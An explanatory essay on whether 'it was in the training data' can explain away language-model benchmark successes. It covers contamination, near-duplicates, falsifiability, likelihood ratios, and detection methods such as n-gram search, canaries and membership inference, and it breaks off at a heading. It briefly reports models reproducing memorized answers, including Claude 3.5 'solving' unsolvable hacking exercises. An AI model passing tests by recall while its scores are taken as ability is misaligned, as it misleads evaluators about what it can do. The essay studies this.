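# "It was in the training data": can this objection explain away every success of a language model?

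## What do people mean when they say "it was in the training data"?

"It was in the training data" is a common reply to claims about what large language models can do. A large language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns to produce text from an enormous body of existing text, its training data. When a model does well on an exam or a set of hard problems, the objection is that those problems, or very similar ones, were in its training data. If so, the score reflects recall and is a poor guide to how the model will do on new problems. Researchers call it *contamination* when training data contains test items, or text close enough to them to raise the score. "Leakage" usually means the same thing.

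The objection is ambiguous largely because "it" can refer to different things. One person may mean that the exact question and its answer were in the data, while another means only that a textbook explaining the method was. These claims have different consequences, and telling them apart requires a rough idea of how developers train and test a model.

### Training and testing

A developer collects text, mostly from the web, including articles, forum threads and computer code. A program then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which together turn any stretch of text into a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts the weights so that the token that actually comes next in the collected text gets a higher probability. In symbols, it lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over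 all the tokens xₜ in the data.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, explain that the weights hold statistical relationships learned from the text, and that in memorization these relationships are strong enough for the model to generate the original. Training doesn't store documents for later lookup, so memorization is a matter of degree. Suppose a test question and its answer total 50 tokens, and the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. If every correct token has a probability of 0.99, the model reproduces the whole passage verbatim about 60% of the time. At 0.9 per token, it does so only about 0.5% of the time, although it has clearly learned much of the passage.

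After this first stage, called pretraining, developers train the model further on tasks they choose. They give it worked examples to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems on which a correct answer earns a reward (reinforcement learning). Test items can enter the training data at any stage. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3 and found exact copies of puzzles from a public logic test in the reinforcement-learning set. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

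A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which no text entered its training data. Developers usually state one, but the true date can differ, for instance when a later stage of training adds newer text.

A benchmark is a standardized test for models, with a fixed set of questions or tasks and a fixed way of scoring. One example, from Ananya's *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, is MMLU, which has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, from anatomy to world history. Besides using benchmark scores for publicity, developers use them to choose the mix of training data and even which version of a model to release, according to the course that includes RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*.

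Public tests get into training data mostly in ordinary ways, because the questions are online and developers scrape the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials that work through its problems, collections of practice questions for the later training stages, and deliberate inclusion by people who want a higher place on a leaderboard. Sometimes the material is public before the benchmark exists. SWE-bench, a programming test, consists of real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects, and the human-written fix for each bug was already on the code-sharing site GitHub before the test was built. A model trained on public code can therefore have seen the solutions even if nobody leaked the test.

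Developers try to prevent this by *decontamination*, the removal of test items from the data before training, usually by matching strings of characters or words. String matching can find an *exact duplicate*, a training text that contains a test item word for word apart from formatting. It is poor at finding a *near-duplicate*, which shares no long string with the test item but poses the same problem, or one solved by the same steps (Spiesberger and colleagues say "semantic duplicate"). They found one for a benchmark exercise that requires a function to flatten a nested list. The training data contained a function that does the same job under a different name and by a different procedure. A search for shared strings would not connect the two, though a programmer would see at once that they do the same job.

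### Four versions of the objection

A language model is given a school problem: *Maria has 24 apples. She gives a quarter of them to her brother and then buys 10 more. How many apples does she have?* A quarter of 24 is 6, which leaves 18, and 10 more make 28. The model answers 28, and somebody objects that "it was in the training data". The table lists what the data might have contained, starting with the claim that most discounts the model's success.

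| Version of the objection | What the training data held |
|---|---|
| The exact item | The same sentences about Maria, followed by "28" |
| The item in other words | "A quarter of Maria's two dozen apples went to her brother. After buying ten, what was her total?", followed by "28" |
| The same template | "Tom has 60 stamps. He gives a fifth of them to his cousin and then buys 15 more. How many stamps does he have?", followed by "63" |
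| Only the method | "A tank holds 80 litres. An eighth leaks out overnight, and in the morning a farmer pours in 25 litres. How much is in the tank?", with the steps that lead to 95 |

If the data held the exact item and the model relied on it, the 28 is no evidence that the model can do arithmetic. If Maria started with 36 apples instead, the right answer would be 37, but the model might well output 28 again. On new problems, its score should fall to what it can achieve without a copy to rely on. This is the version of the objection most people have in mind. Art Keller, whom the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted in 2025, called it "the equivalent of an open book test", taken by someone who has the book of answers.

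If the training data contained the test item in different words, we should expect the model to do just as badly on a new problem as if it had seen the exact wording, since it has still only connected one particular question with one particular answer. But it will still answer the old question correctly when it is reworded, so an examiner who rephrases the test and sees the score hold up has not ruled out that the model saw a paraphrase. Decontamination by string matching doesn't rule this out either.

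A model that has seen many problems in the template of Tom's stamps has in effect learned the formula n − n/k + m and the kind of sentence that calls for it, so it can handle new names and numbers. Its score would not fall on a fresh test built from the same template, but it would struggle if the template changed, for example if the brother hands two apples back. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term *shallow generalization* for a pattern like this, in which training on near-duplicates of some test items raises the score on unseen items of the same test, but not on related tests.

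In the remaining case, only the method was in the data. The model has to recognize that a problem about apples takes the same steps as one it saw about a water tank. It should do well on any new problem that a method in the data can solve, whatever the story, and fail on problems that need a method that wasn't there. Applying a known method to new problems is roughly what a teacher hopes a pupil will learn to do. Someone who raises the objection only in this sense accepts most of what the model's admirers claim, but not that the model can invent methods.

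The boundaries between the four versions are not sharp. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This includes a more general problem with the same algorithm, so their definition extends well beyond reworded items to cases where the model has learned a method. Nobody has a principled way to separate the versions. But they predict different results on new problems, so they can be tested.

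### From a technical worry to a public dispute

Developers were checking for contamination by 2020, when models had begun to learn from a large part of the web. That year, OpenAI checked GPT-3 by looking for runs of 13 words that appeared in both a test item and the training text. Spiesberger and colleagues still use this method as a baseline. Citing the research group Epoch AI, they report that training corpora have since grown by a factor of thousands. They reasonably infer that the corpora now contain more test items, unless filtering has improved enough to keep them out.

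The wider public heard of the objection through GPT-4. OpenAI launched the model on 14 March 2023 and advertised its "human-level performance" on professional and academic tests, according to *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*. The result people repeated was its reported 90th-percentile score on the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. Later that month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a post in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil.

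Their first complaint was that OpenAI may have tested the model on its own training data. They pointed out that GPT-4 solved easy programming puzzles from before its September 2021 cutoff but failed newer ones. They also criticized OpenAI's check for contamination, which removed the spaces and symbols from each test item, picked three random strings of 50 characters, and looked for any of them in the training text. They wrote that this check would miss a problem whose names and numbers had been changed. For example, changing Maria's apples to Tom's stamps leaves no string of 50 characters in common, so the check would pass the problem as clean.

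The second complaint applies even without contamination in this narrow sense. The AI Snake Oil post calls memorization "a spectrum". It argues that a model trained on such a large corpus has inevitably seen examples close to any exam question, and can get away with shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's post made a similar point about riddles. You may never have practised for the riddle a friend asks you, but you have probably heard it because you grew up with the same books and television.

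According to a footnote in the post, most of the exams OpenAI used were publicly available, but the bar exam was apparently new, prepared with outside collaborators. The most famous result was therefore the least open to the objection that the exact questions were in the training data. Only looser versions of the objection could apply to it, and anyone who makes them has to concede that the model answered questions it had not seen.

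Narayanan and Kapoor offered sensitivity to phrasing as another symptom of memorization. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had changed some details in a business-school exam question, in a way that would not have fooled a person, and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT got it wrong. A reader who tried Mitchell's prompt on GPT-4 reported under the AI Snake Oil post that it answered correctly every time. Mitchell's single example and one reader's few prompts are both weak evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wanted a more elaborate experiment.

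Outsiders could not settle the question because OpenAI had not published the training data. According to Ananya, OpenAI's technical report did acknowledge that the data included parts of two public benchmarks, BIG-bench and DROP. Speaking about undisclosed data in general, the language researcher Erik Arakelyan told her, "There’s no way to prove or disprove it" unless the company releases the datasets.

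### Who presses the objection now, and who answers it

In February 2026 OpenAI raised the objection against SWE-bench Verified, a vetted selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI had published it in 2024, and the industry had used it since then to measure progress in programming. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model OpenAI tested, including its competitors' models, could reproduce the original repair or verbatim details of the problem statement for certain tasks. Students who have seen the answers "will certainly do better than those without", it says, and OpenAI has stopped reporting the scores. This is the exact-item version of the objection, supported by evidence from a company that had relied on the test. However, the evidence covers only some of the tasks, and the same audit found that many of the tests rejected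 correct solutions, which lowers scores.

Spiesberger and colleagues hypothesize more broadly that "increased LLM performance on reasoning benchmarks partly reflects an increase in soft contamination", meaning training on near-duplicates. By saying "partly", they leave open that other things have improved too.

James Fodor's *Line Goes Up?* (2025) extends the objection beyond individual test items. It argues that even a model that has memorized no answers can learn "statistical regularities associated with that task" from example problems, and so score higher on the benchmark. Similarly, coaching someone for an IQ test raises their score but makes it a worse predictor of anything else.

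Something like this is now routine in the industry, and it need not involve cheating. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes it from contamination. Developers use what they know about a test when they decide what to train on, which is "not a malpractice" but still distorts comparisons between models. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Moritz Hardt considers benchmarks broken but not beyond repair. He has written a book on them and studied why they drove progress despite their flaws.

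Other sceptics start from failures. In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) gave models variations of simple problems that kept both structure and difficulty unchanged, yet the scores fluctuated strongly. Models trained to reason step by step did clearly better than ordinary ones but still fluctuated. The researchers suggest that leaked test sets might explain why models look stronger on standard benchmarks. They are right to be tentative, because a model can be erratic on easy problems for reasons unrelated to leakage.

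Replies to the objection rarely deny that contamination happens. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote new problems to match an old public test. Several models did worse on the new problems, but the leading models did barely any worse. They nevertheless concluded that "many of the most overfit models are still capable of reasoning" and that contamination was probably not the whole reason for inflated scores.

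*The Contamination Paradox* comes closest to claiming that contamination is real but explains little. It starts from the finding that scores rise with the number of copies of a benchmark in the pretraining data. It then discusses a 2025 result by Bordt and colleagues, who found little or no effect in "overtrained" models, which are trained on far more text than is usual for their size. Frontier models are commonly overtrained. If the result holds for them, stray copies of a test in the web data cannot explain much of their scores. The result does not rule out an effect from near-duplicates in the later training stages, where Spiesberger and colleagues ran their experiments, so both findings can be true.

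Some of the disagreement is more about how far models can generalize beyond their training data than about test items. Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalize within the range of data they were trained on and tend to break down outside it, and he repeated the argument in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM, 2025). *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a 2026 piece by Marcus, calls benchmark success "a limited indicator of general intelligence". The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati similarly says that a language model performs "approximate retrieval" from its training text. But the blogger shash42, in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, observes that on many requests outside the training data, in programming for example, "models do generalize, especially if they are a combination of seen distributions". Marcus could agree and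 still deny that a combination of familiar things lies outside the training range. According to shash42, it is a mistake to treat "outside" as fixed, because users try a model on something else each time it gains a new ability.

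## How can the objection absorb any success?

If a model solves a problem that a mathematician wrote yesterday and has shown to nobody, a sceptic can still reply that something like it must have been in the training data. This may be true, but a sceptic can say the same about any problem the model solves, so it is fair to ask what result would count against the objection.

The reply amounts to "somewhere in the data there is a text like this one". This is an existential statement, a claim that something exists at some unspecified place. One of the philosopher Karl Popper's examples in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* is "There are white ravens". A single white raven would verify it, but no number of black ones could refute it, because nobody can search the whole world. For the same reason, "All ravens are black" can never be proved, though one white raven would refute it. Popper held that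 a scientific theory must rule something out, so he classed existential statements, taken on their own, as metaphysical.

Popper considered existential statements unfalsifiable only when they have no limit of place or time. Anyone can check whether there is a family of white ravens in the New York zoo by going to look. A training corpus is similarly limited, since it is finite and the developer can search it. The objection is therefore testable in principle. It becomes untestable in practice when outsiders can't search the corpus and nobody has settled how closely a training text must resemble the model's answer to count as a match.

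### Secret data and a loose standard

OpenAI keeps GPT-4's training data secret. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on arguments against attributing minds to language models, observes that developers typically do this, which makes clear proof of contamination rare. The secrecy hampers both sceptics and admirers of the models.

Even with full access to the training data, a search for matching text can refute only the claim that the exact test item was there. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-source models, the developers scanned all their training data for runs of eight word pieces that also occur in a benchmark. They removed every document that matched one of the 18 benchmarks on which they report results, but they warn that string matching misses paraphrases and translations.

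The other difficulty is the phrase "like this one". *Deflating Deflationism* discusses the false-belief task, a psychological test of whether someone understands that another person can be mistaken. If a researcher changes only the names of the characters, one might reasonably call the new version contaminated. A different scenario with different beliefs is a better test, but the paper calls how different it must be a "murky theoretical question" and suggests that the sceptic ought to have an answer. Without one, the sceptic can always point to some respect in which a new problem resembles an old text.

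Open data and a stated standard remove both difficulties, at least in part. Spiesberger and colleagues used Olmo 3, whose training data is open, and defined what counts as a duplicate, so their search could either find duplicates or fail to find them. They found a duplicate for every exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and none for MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. The result also depended on how far they looked. For 28% of the problems from the contest site CodeForces, the most similar training text was a duplicate, but when they checked the hundred most similar texts in each dataset, the share with at least one duplicate rose to 76%. They had also sampled only 1% of the pretraining data, so someone could still maintain that the other 99% contains a duplicate of a MuSR puzzle. But anyone with enough money could check that claim, because it is about a definite place and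 a definite kind of text.

### The retreat from one version to the next

In a dispute about a closed model, the standard for what counts as "in the training data" tends to shift. In the earlier example of the school problem about Maria's apples, a sceptic first says that the problem itself was in the data. The developer searches for the text and finds nothing, so the sceptic replies that a paraphrase must have been there. An examiner then writes a problem with new names and numbers, and when the model solves it, the sceptic says that it had seen the template. The examiner adds a step in which the brother hands two apples back. The model solves that too, and the sceptic says that it had seen the method. The sceptic describes all of these as being "in the training data", so both sides may miss how much the sceptic has conceded.

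None of these moves is unreasonable in itself, because each improvement in testing still leaves some ways for the training data to help. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by the countermeasures it survives. Keeping a medical test private does not help much if its questions come from published case reports, since the model may have read the reports. If the examiners control for such sources, the model may still have read about the outcome. For example, a question may ask which gene causes a disease, given the evidence available in some earlier year, when a model with a later cutoff has already read about the discovery. And a new question about something still unknown may follow the pattern of old ones. A sceptic who moves down this list as the tests improve may just be pointing out the flaws that remain.

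Imre Lakatos (1973), in the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, gave a more lenient test than Popper's for distinguishing a legitimate retreat from an evasion. He pointed out that when a fact contradicts a theory, scientists usually look for a rescue hypothesis instead of abandoning the theory. If a planet strayed from its calculated path, a follower of Newton might suppose that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and would then calculate the unknown planet's position, mass and velocity. This rescues the theory, but it also gives astronomers a place to look for the new planet. Lakatos called a research programme progressive if it leads to new facts in this way, and degenerating if its theories are "fabricated only in order to accommodate known facts".

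By this test, the move from exact duplicates to near-duplicates was a good one. It suggested an experiment that the older version gave no reason to run, which is to train a model on reworded versions of half of a test and see whether its score rises on the other half. When Spiesberger and colleagues did this with MuSR, the score rose about equally on both halves. With ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rewording barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered the score. The new version of the objection could have been wrong, and the results favoured it for MuSR but not for ZebraLogic. By contrast, the bare reply that the data must have contained something close enough implies only that the model solved the problem, which was already known.

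Lakatos also wanted critics to be patient. A young programme may need decades before it predicts anything, and he thought one could honestly keep trying to improve a degenerating programme, provided that its record stayed public. A sceptic about language models would therefore write down, before each new test, whether they expect the model to fail, and keep the wrong forecasts public.

### Explanations that come after the result

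It may seem unfair to discount an explanation because it came after the success. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether predicting a fact supports a theory more than accommodating it, which means fitting the theory to a fact already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets out the positions. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impress mainly the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes held that a mere guess is no better supported for being made before the evidence is known, and that predictions seem special only because the people who make them usually have other grounds for their theory. If this is right, a sceptic's explanation of a success is no weaker for being given afterwards, as long as there are independent grounds for it.

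Patrick Maher's thought experiment supports the opposite view, that correct predictions earn more trust than explanations given afterwards. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the results and adds "heads" for the hundredth. Another writes down all 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 prove correct. Their lists are identical, but most of us would bet only on the second person's prediction for the hundredth toss, because 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method. A sceptic who correctly predicts which problems a model will fail earns trust in the same way, but not one who only explains 99 successes after they happen, even if every explanation fits the facts.

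John Worrall's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, fits the objection particularly well. A theory often leaves some quantity open, and the data then fix it. For example, the wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, but one can compute it from the pattern of light and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. The bands support the completed theory only if there is already some reason to think that light is a wave. The objection leaves open how similar a training text must be to a problem for the model to solve it. When a model solves a problem unlike anything the sceptic can find in public, the sceptic may conclude that models can get by with less similar texts than people had thought. The sceptic has then used the success to set the required degree of similarity, so it can't also be evidence that the model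 depends on similar texts. Evidence for that would have to come from the model failing on new problems that fall below this degree of similarity.

This does not make every late explanation weak. Deborah Mayo asks whether a claim has passed a severe test, one that it would probably have failed if it were false. If a teacher calculates a class's average from the list of scores, the claim about the average comes entirely from the data, but it could hardly have passed if it were wrong. Similarly, Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's training data, to their own surprise, after the Olmo team had reported its ZebraLogic scores. The claim that the copies were there is still about as secure as such claims get, because a search of open data would have found none if none existed.

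Contamination is a form of accommodation, because a model trained on a test fits it much as a theory fits the observations it was built from. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argue that the danger of accommodation is overfitting, where a theory follows the accidents of its data too closely, and machine learning researchers use the same word for the same fault. So a sceptic who discounts scores on questions the model has trained on relies on a principle that also counts against explanations invented after the result. *State of the field*, a review of this debate, considers a scientist who passes off accommodated data as predicted, and finds that the deception seems to undercut her results. A developer who presents scores on training items as if they were new does something similar, and so does a sceptic who says "as I expected" about a result he had not forecast.

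### An illustration with invented numbers

The purely illustrative numbers below show the drawback of widening the objection. They compare the hypothesis that a model *needs to have seen the item* with the hypothesis that it *can solve new items*, and the last column adds a widened objection.

| Result | Needs to have seen the item | Can solve new items | Needs to have seen something like it |
|---|---|---|---|
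| Solves a public problem | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Solves a new problem | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fails a new problem | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Bayes' rule says how to use it:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

For a public problem the ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so a correct answer leaves the odds unchanged and the sceptic is right to be unimpressed. For a new problem the ratio is 0.8/0.1 = 8 in favour of the ability to solve new items. Someone who began with even odds should move to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. Someone who began at 10 to 1 against the ability should still think it slightly less likely than not. If the model had failed the new problem, the ratio would have been 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 in the sceptic's favour.

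Now the sceptic widens the objection, so that the model only needs to have seen something like the problem, and "like" is broad enough to give success a probability of 0.8. The ratio for the correct answer goes back to 1, so the success no longer counts against the objection. But the ratio for a wrong answer is now 0.2/0.2, which is also 1. The widened objection doesn't predict that the model will fail the next new problem, so if the model does fail, the sceptic can't count that as evidence for the objection. The two sides now expect the same results on these problems, even if they disagree about how the model gets them.

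The sceptic could have made a smaller change to the objection and said that the model needs to have seen the template. The predicted probability of success would then be 0.8 for a new problem in an old template and perhaps 0.1 for a problem in a new one. The success already observed would no longer count against the objection, but a test with new templates would distinguish the hypotheses as clearly as before.

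Multiplying such ratios is valid only if the results are independent under each hypothesis. Ten independent correct answers with a ratio of 8 each would give 8¹⁰, or more than a billion to one. But suppose all ten problems share one template. If the model has learned the template, it will probably solve all ten, and if not, it will probably solve none. In the extreme case, where one answer determines the other nine, the ratio for all ten is still 8. Likewise, ten wrong answers caused by one confusing phrase in the instructions are roughly one piece of evidence against the model.

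### What a testable objection predicts

Some sceptics do make a prediction. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that human-level general intelligence in machines is mathematically impossible, and they use contamination to answer people who cite benchmark scores. They concede that a compromised test doesn't show that the ability is missing. But they predict that machines will be unable to cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material" when tests use withheld and constantly renewed material.

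Taken literally, this is too strong. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) points out that a model can add two numbers without having seen that sum before. Landgrebe and Smith grant that models make measurable, if more modest, progress on tests that resist contamination. So they need a looser sense of "absent", and the prediction can't fail until somebody specifies how loose. They also expect the decisive evidence to come from tests that resist optimization, but they are confident that any test of reliability will itself become a target of optimization. If they are right, nobody will ever be able to run the test that their prediction calls for.

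More modest forms of the objection have testable consequences. The table lists four of these consequences, each with another possible cause that a fair test has to rule out.

| Prediction | Versions of the objection that lead us to expect it | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A score gap: the model does better on the old public test than on new problems of equal difficulty | The exact item or a paraphrase was in the data; also the template, if the new problems use different ones | The new problems are harder |
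| Verbatim recall: given the start of an item, the model completes it word for word | The exact item was in the data | The ending is easy to guess |
| Sensitivity to rewording: the score falls when only the wording changes | The exact item was in the data | The new wording is less clear |
| No gain on related tests: a higher score on one test comes without improvement on others that need the same skill | The exact item, a paraphrase or the template was in the data | The other tests are too hard, or need a different skill after all |

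The first row's condition of equal difficulty is easy to overlook. Landgrebe and Smith compare scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, the public programming test, with scores of roughly 23% for comparable models on SWE-bench Pro when it was released. The newer test uses code that is not publicly available, but its tasks are also deliberately longer and harder. Landgrebe and Smith rightly say that this accounts for part of the difference, though we can't determine how much from the two scores alone.

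Verbatim recall looks like more direct evidence. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of the words of various riddles and asked for the rest. All nine completed a widely circulated one that begins "I speak without a mouth", while none could complete certain others, as one would expect if recall depends on how often a text occurs online. But a correct completion may also be a good guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared passages from a model's training data with passages that were not in it. On Wikipedia text, OLMo 2 32B produced the right ten-token ending for unseen passages about 24% as often as for seen ones. The model can't have memorized the unseen passages, so a test of recall needs a baseline of this kind. Even real recall shows only that the model has seen the text, and it might have been able to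 solve the problem anyway.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* tested sensitivity to wording by giving models 100 MMLU questions in their original form, in paraphrase and with indirect references. A drop in scores could mean only that the new versions were harder. To partly address this, the test included subjects whose questions are widespread online, such as law, and subjects whose questions are less common there, such as history. If models rely on familiar wording, scores should drop more in law, whereas clumsy rewriting should hurt both subjects about equally. Angulo and colleagues add that testers should choose their changes before they see any scores. Someone who tries fifty rewordings and reports only the one that makes the model fail has found very little, because a few large drops will occur by chance.

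A model that gets a question wrong after its wording is changed may still understand what it is answering. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although they know that the Ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this that people cannot reason. *Deflating Deflationism* compares this with an old riddle about a boy hurt in a crash, whose surgeon turns out to be his mother. Models still gave that answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died in the crash. In both cases, people and models seem to recognize a familiar pattern and answer before checking the details.

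The evidence on related tests is mixed. After Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of MuSR puzzles, its score on another test of detective reasoning did not change, which fits the objection. However, Olmo 3 scored only 28% on that test, against about 24% for random guessing, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. By contrast, training on near-duplicates of the MBPP exercises raised the score on HumanEval, another set of programming problems, from 55% to 67%. Either the model had learned something about programming in general, or HumanEval is so close to MBPP that it hardly counts as a different test. Choosing between these readings after seeing the result reopens the question of what "like this one" means. Testers can avoid both problems by naming the related test in advance and picking one on which the model already scores clearly above chance.

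### Unproven objections and convenient excuses

The objection can be true even when the person making it can't prove it. Angulo and colleagues imagine two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by working through the questions and the other by using the answer key. You can't tell them apart by score. With a closed model, the developer holds the evidence, so a sceptic's failure to produce the text doesn't prove that it wasn't in the training data. When the training data is unknown, it is reasonable to conclude that a public test score doesn't settle the matter, but not that the model can't do the task.

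People who believe in a model's abilities can likewise explain away its failures by saying that somebody prompted it badly. *Deflating Deflationism* defends this kind of reply in some cases by distinguishing competence, the ability itself, from performance, what shows on a given occasion. Models used to be notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so the mistake resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning. This is a good excuse because we can test it. If it is right, the model should do better when the word is spelled out with spaces between the letters.

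Without such a consequence, "it was badly prompted" means only that there is some prompt with which the model would have succeeded. That is an existential statement too, and no number of failures can refute it. It may even be trivially true. As *How much do language models memorize?* notes, people can get language models to output almost any string, and one way is to put the answer in the prompt. So the believer also has to say in advance which prompts, how many attempts and which tools are fair, and then count a failure within those limits against the model. Few publications give enough information to check this. In a sample of model documentation and evaluation papers, Angulo and colleagues found that 13% reported how much effort had gone into getting the best out of the model. The figure is rough, since the people who coded the documents often disagreed.

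## Can anyone check whether a test item was in the training data, and how much does it add to the score?

A developer can check, within limits, because it has the training data, but outsiders depend on what it publishes. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, examined the flagship models of 30 developers, counting only results released before September 2024. For nine models, the public had enough information to judge how far the training data overlapped with the tests. Four developers had released the data, and five (OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Apple and Writer) had published an analysis. The other 21, among them Anthropic, Google and xAI, reported scores on public tests without adequate overlap figures. The count is two years old and covers none of today's leading models.

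The researchers' count of nine is also generous, because they did not grade the quality of each analysis. They included GPT-4, although the same paper cites the model's failures on newer programming problems as evidence against OpenAI's claim that its CodeForces results were uncontaminated.

### Searching for matching strings

A developer with the training data usually searches it for runs of words or tokens from the test items, called *n-grams*, where n is the length of the run. Developers choose different lengths. OpenAI used 13 words to check GPT-3, and Meta used 8 tokens for Llama 3, according to Liu's (2025) conference talk *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*.

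A search for long runs of matching words can miss an item after a one-word edit. The problem about Maria's apples has 24 words, so it contains twelve 13-word runs, all of which include the word "brother". If the copy in the training data had "cousin" instead, a 13-word search would miss it. Searching for shorter runs finds more edited copies, but it also flags stock phrases, which don't show that the item was in the training data.

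Even a long match between a test item and the training data doesn't always mean that the question was in the data. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test with questions about Wikipedia passages. Most web corpora will contain the passages, whether or not they contain the questions. Filtering can also fail because of a software bug, and outsiders have to trust that the developer did it properly.

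Test authors can make the search easier by putting a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, in every file of the test. Developers can then delete any document that contains it, and a model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on such a document. BIG-bench introduced canary strings, but parts of BIG-bench still ended up in GPT-4's training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues explain that many tests have no canary, and that anyone who copies the questions elsewhere can leave it out. The sources people use to build a test usually don't contain it either. The string can also raise false alarms, since people sometimes quote it without the questions.

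### Asking the model to finish the text

An outsider who sees only a model's answers can test for verbatim recall by giving the model the start of an item, sometimes with the name of the benchmark, and checking whether it reproduces the rest. Such tests need a baseline for how often a model would guess the rest correctly without having seen the item.

The harder problem is that people don't agree on what it means for a text to be "in the training data". Liu gives the example of a writer who suspects a model was trained on his article because it completes the second half word for word. A court gives him access to the developer's 10 trillion tokens of training data, but he still has to decide what to search for and whether a paraphrase or a Chinese translation would count.

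*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), the paper by Liu and colleagues behind the talk, defines training-set membership broadly, counting a text as a member if it shares at least one n-gram with any training document. Two experiments show that a model can complete a text verbatim even when the text is not a member under this definition.

In one experiment reported by Liu, researchers trained a model, collected texts that it completed verbatim, deleted those texts from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of them. A much stricter filter, which removed everything that shared an n-gram with the texts, reduced this to about 1%. Some of the surviving completions came from near-duplicates that the filter had missed. Others needed no copy, such as the continuation of a list that begins "Part I, Part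 II, Part III".

The second experiment worked in the opposite direction. The researchers took a news sentence the model had never seen, about the sprinter Noah Lyles's time in the Olympic 100 metres, and trained the model on garbled versions of it. These had random capitals, missing pieces and foreign characters in the gaps, so that none shared an n-gram with the original. After a few training steps, the model could complete the original sentence word for word, although a search of the training data for shared strings would have found nothing.

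Liu and colleagues still regard a verbatim completion as strong evidence that the text, or something very close to it, was in the data. A completion therefore supports either the exact-item or the paraphrase version of the objection, but doesn't show which. A developer can also truthfully report finding no matching strings in the data for a text that its model can complete verbatim.

A model gives more convincing evidence of memorization when it correctly answers a question that lacks the information needed to answer it. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues mention a case found by the research organization Transluce, in which Claude 3.5 "solved" hacking exercises that were broken and had no working solution, because it had memorized the answers. Both cases below include this kind of evidence.

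### Membership inference

*Membership inference* uses the probabilities a model assigns to a text to judge whether the text was in its training data. Training raises the probabilities of the training texts, so a text with unusually high probabilities may have been among them. A method called Min-K% Prob uses only the least probable words, on the assumption that an unseen text will usually contain a few words with very low probabilities, while a memorized one won't.

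It is hard to check whether a single text was in the training data. A model assigns high probabilities to a standard legal notice whether or not that particular copy was in the data. Developers also typically train on most documents about once, which leaves only a faint trace. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) notes that tests of individual texts perform near chance on real pretraining data. Reported successes are hard to interpret because researchers often compare older texts from the training data with newer texts outside it, so a method can succeed by detecting a text's date.

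Pooling the evidence from a whole dataset works much better. Lau and colleagues have a model predict words in a document, first with the document alone and then with three similar documents from the same dataset placed before it. The extra context tends to improve the predictions if the document is new to the model and worsen them if the model has memorized it. The predictions change at only about one position in ten, so the method concentrates on positions where a change is likely.

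Lau and colleagues tried this on 11 open models with known training data. They measured the chance that a dataset the model had seen would score higher than one it hadn't, where guessing would give 0.5. Their method reached 0.95, compared with 0.60 for Min-K% Prob and 0.73 for a test of verbatim completion. The unseen datasets were all newer than the models, so the problem with dates may affect this result too. They also audited commercial models, but they call those results mainly exploratory and say some are unreliable.

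### Shuffling the questions

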